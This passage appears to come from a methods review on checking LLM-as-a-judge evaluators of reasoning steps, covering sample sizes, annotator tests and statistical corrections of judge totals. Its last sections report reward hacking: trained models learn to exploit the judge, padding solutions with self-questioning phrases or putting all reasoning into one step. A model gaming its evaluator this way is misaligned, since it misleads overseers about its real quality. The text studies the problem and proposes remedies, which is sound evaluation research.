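Each solution had only one annotator, so nobody can tell whether 0.73 is close to the agreement between two humans. Having a second person label 50 of the solutions would have given a rough answer with a tenth more annotation work. Pathak and colleagues instead compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o (82% within one point) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75%), but models can share mistakes that a human would notice.

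### A checklist and a different question

Xie and colleagues give each problem a checklist of recommended steps, known mistakes and optional insights. The judge decides which items apply to a solution and names the step where each one applies. To check the judge, Xie and colleagues labelled ten solutions from each of ten points in training, so the check covers the model being trained as it changed. The results support using the judge for this task, at least on the items that came up often.

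The checklists contain about 1.3 known mistakes per problem, or roughly 126 for 100 solutions, but these mistakes did not often appear in the solutions. Even among solutions with wrong answers, the judge found the listed mistake in only 24% of cases, so the sample probably contains 30 or fewer, which is too few to show how reliably the judge notices mistakes.

When the judge assessed ten solutions ten times each, its verdicts matched 98% of the time, though a judge can also repeat a mistake consistently. Replacing it with a much smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, lowered the trained model's average accuracy only from 72.5% to 71.0%, still above the 69.0% of an earlier method that gives each solution a single checklist score. These accuracies were measured against answer keys, so they are good evidence that the training works without a particularly strong judge.

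The paper's most striking claim depends on a different use of a judge, which had to decide, without a checklist, whether each step was correct. After training, the model solved 14 of 30 competition problems, and the judge found no wrong step in any of the 14 solutions. Agreement on whether a solution "expands the product correctly" is a poor guide to how often a judge catches an error that nobody has listed. Even if the judge was perfect, zero flawed solutions out of 14 is compatible with a true rate of flawed solutions of up to 22%.

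### One annotator and a stretched sample

Kim and colleagues chose their 50 explanations to span the full range of automatic scores. This ensures the annotator sees both good and bad explanations, but it also raises the correlation, because very good and very bad explanations are easy to rank. If ordinary explanations varied half as much as the chosen ones and the judge's errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.83 would drop to about 0.60.

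With only 50 items, the correlation of 0.69 for completeness has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.8. One annotator labeled every item, so that person's habits affect all the labels. The published scores average three judges, but the check covers only Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated the same explanations quite differently.

These weaknesses matter less here because all three judges gave the team's models clearly higher overall scores than models trained only to find the right move, and because the paper's main results come from a program that checks claims against a chess engine.

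### How much a small sample can show

Suppose that a judge agrees with humans on 80% of the items in a check. Wilson's formula gives an interval for the true rate, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 50 independent items, the interval runs from 67% to 89%. With 500, it runs from 76% to 83%.

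Steps from the same solution are not independent, because a judge that misunderstands the problem, or misses an error that later steps inherit, may mislabel several steps in a row. The usual adjustment divides the number of steps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of steps per solution and ρ is the correlation, within a solution, between whether the judge labels one step correctly and whether it labels another correctly. If 500 steps come from 50 solutions and ρ is 0.3, they carry about as much information as 135 independent steps, and the interval widens to between 72% and 86%. A researcher who doesn't want to guess ρ can resample whole solutions many times and see how much the result varies.

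The catch rate is even less certain because it depends only on the wrong steps, so adding hundreds of correct steps would not narrow its interval. If 25 of 500 steps are wrong and the judge catches 20 of them, its catch rate is 80%, with an interval from 61% to 91% even if the errors are independent.

### Doing the check properly

A sound check goes roughly like this:

1. Sample whole solutions from every level of difficulty and from every model that the judge will assess. Leave out any that helped to write or tune the prompt.
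2. Have two people label each solution separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should follow the same definition of a wrong step as the judge's prompt.
3. Record how often the two people agree, then resolve their disagreements before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts.
4. Report the acceptance rate on correct steps (TPR) and the catch rate on wrong steps (TNR), with intervals, for each source of solutions.
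5. Repeat the check when the judge, its prompt or the models being judged change.

Wrong steps are often rare, so labeling a larger share of the steps that the judge rejected can help find more of them, as long as the calculation adjusts for the uneven sampling. Suppose that a judge accepts 9,000 steps and rejects 1,000, and experts label 200 from each group. They find 10 wrong steps among the accepted ones and 120 among the rejected ones. Counting only the labeled steps, the judge caught 120 of 130 errors, or 92%. But 5% of the accepted sample and 60% of the rejected sample were wrong, which scales to about 450 errors among all accepted steps and 600 among all rejected steps. The judge therefore caught about 600 of 1,050 errors, or 57%.

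### Tests for replacing an annotator

These figures don't show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining annotators. It requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical when a single proof takes more than an hour to label.

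Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item, but any annotators can supply them:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a second panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a small margin below the human panel's.

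The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the humans' alpha is 0.60, replacing one label may lower it by at most 0.04.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and in 47% with the best prompt for each combination. On an image dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups at least as accurate as a typical human passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

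These datasets mostly cover topics such as irony, abuse and preferences, so the pass rates don't apply to reasoning steps. A pass also shows only that the judge can fill one of three places on a panel, not that it is as good as the panel by itself. The test can't detect a bias that the judge and the humans share.

The team recommends the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. The law students' ratings of the human-rights assessments had an alpha of 0.09, which is below this minimum. The three checks from 2026 could not use the test either, because none collected three human labels per item.

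### Correcting a judge's total

A judge can agree with humans on most items and still give a misleading overall rate. Xie and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to check their checklists, and it called 98% of the items valid. Two authors labelled 100 items and agreed with it on 92. If Gemini rejected two of those 100, the authors must have rejected between six and ten, so the share of valid items was probably closer to 92% than 98%.

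When TPR and TNR are known, a simple formula can correct a total. Let s be the true share of correct steps. The judge accepts some correct steps and some wrong ones:

share accepted = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for s gives:

s = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With a TPR of 0.9, a TNR of 0.8 and 83% of steps accepted, s is 0.63 / 0.7, or 90%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate the human labels that shortens the interval. The formula corrects only the total and can't identify which accepted steps are wrong.

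The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because it divides by TPR + TNR − 1. If the share accepted is off by 3 points, the result is off by about 4 points when the divisor is 0.7, but by 15 points when it is 0.2.

### When the rates don't carry over

The formula also requires the judge's two rates to be the same on the new data as in the check. Suppose a new model makes subtler errors, so the judge's TNR drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If 60% of the model's steps are correct, the judge accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of them. Correcting with the old rates gives 77%, which is further from the true 60% than the uncorrected figure. A better model, with 65% correct steps and the original, more obvious errors, would get a corrected score of 65% and seem much worse than the new model.

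If the formula gives an impossible result, at least one of the rates must have changed or been wrong to begin with. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 should never accept much more than 90% of steps. If it accepts 95%, the formula gives 107% as the share of correct steps.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology exam questions correctly. The divisor, TPR + TNR − 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in accuracy.

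| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's totals, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same rates for both models made a small lead look like a large deficit, and the interval excluded the true difference. Using separate rates avoided this false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

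PPI++ takes the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample of each model's work and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on that sample. It makes a smaller adjustment when the judge is poor, so it never divides by a number close to zero. In this case, its estimates put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

In mathematics, where the judge was better, the models were almost equal (a true difference of +0.3 points), but the correction with shared rates gave a difference of −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. The judge's divisors for the two models did not differ significantly. Finding no clear difference in the rates is therefore not enough to justify sharing them, especially when the models are close. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's rates with their intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge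 is poor or its rates differ between models.

### Training and scoring with the same judge

Training a model on a judge's verdicts reliably changes the judge's error rates on that model's output. The model learns to avoid the errors that the judge detects, but training does not discourage the others. If the same judge then scores the trained model, the score exaggerates the improvement.

Suppose that a model makes 60 calculation errors and leaves 40 gaps in its arguments. A judge that catches 90% of the calculation errors and 10% of the gaps finds 58 of these 100 errors. After training, the model makes 10 calculation errors and leaves 60 gaps, and the judge, with the same catch rate for each type, finds 15 of the 70. Errors have fallen by 30%, but the judge's count has fallen by 74% because its overall catch rate has dropped from 58% to 21%.

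In their survey of training with less human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. Kim and colleagues tested one case by training a chess model with GPT-4o-mini's ratings as part of the reward, then having two other judges rate its explanations from 1 to 5.

| What the training rewarded | GPT-4o's rating | Gemini 3 Flash's rating |
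|---|---|---|
| Good moves only | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Good moves and GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| Good moves and claims checked by a program | 3.42 | 3.50 |

According to the outside judges, rewarding the model for explanations that GPT-4o-mini rated highly did not improve its explanations and may have made them worse. The model often wrote as if thinking aloud, and the team suspects that GPT-4o-mini mistook self-questioning for careful reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's own ratings from before and after training would show how much this inflated its ratings.

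Xie and colleagues saw something similar with the earlier checklist method, where self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 to 25.4 per solution after training. They attribute the increase to a reward for visible effort. In one version of their own method, the model learned to put all its reasoning into a single step, which received all the credit.

The easiest remedy is to score the trained model with a judge from another developer. Pathak and colleagues did this for a related problem. They had found that their reasoning score predicts whether choosing a model's most confident solution gives better reasoning than choosing one at random, but they had used GPT-4o-mini both to produce the score and to measure which reasoning was better. When they used Claude Haiku 4.5 for the latter, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.37. The finding held, but some of the original correlation may have come from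 using the same judge twice. A second judge helps less if it misses the same errors as the first.

Where a program can check the steps, it can replace the judge in training, scoring or both. Kim and colleagues used a program that compares claims about captures, checks and winning chances with the rules of chess and an engine's analysis. Persuasive wording can't make it accept a false claim, but it covers only the kinds of claim they chose. They used it for both the reward and the main scores, so the language-model judges served as a partial outside check.

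For reasoning in ordinary language, the most direct remedy is to collect new human labels for the trained model's solutions. The sample should include many steps that the judge accepted, because any errors that training taught the model to make in ways the judge misses would be among them.
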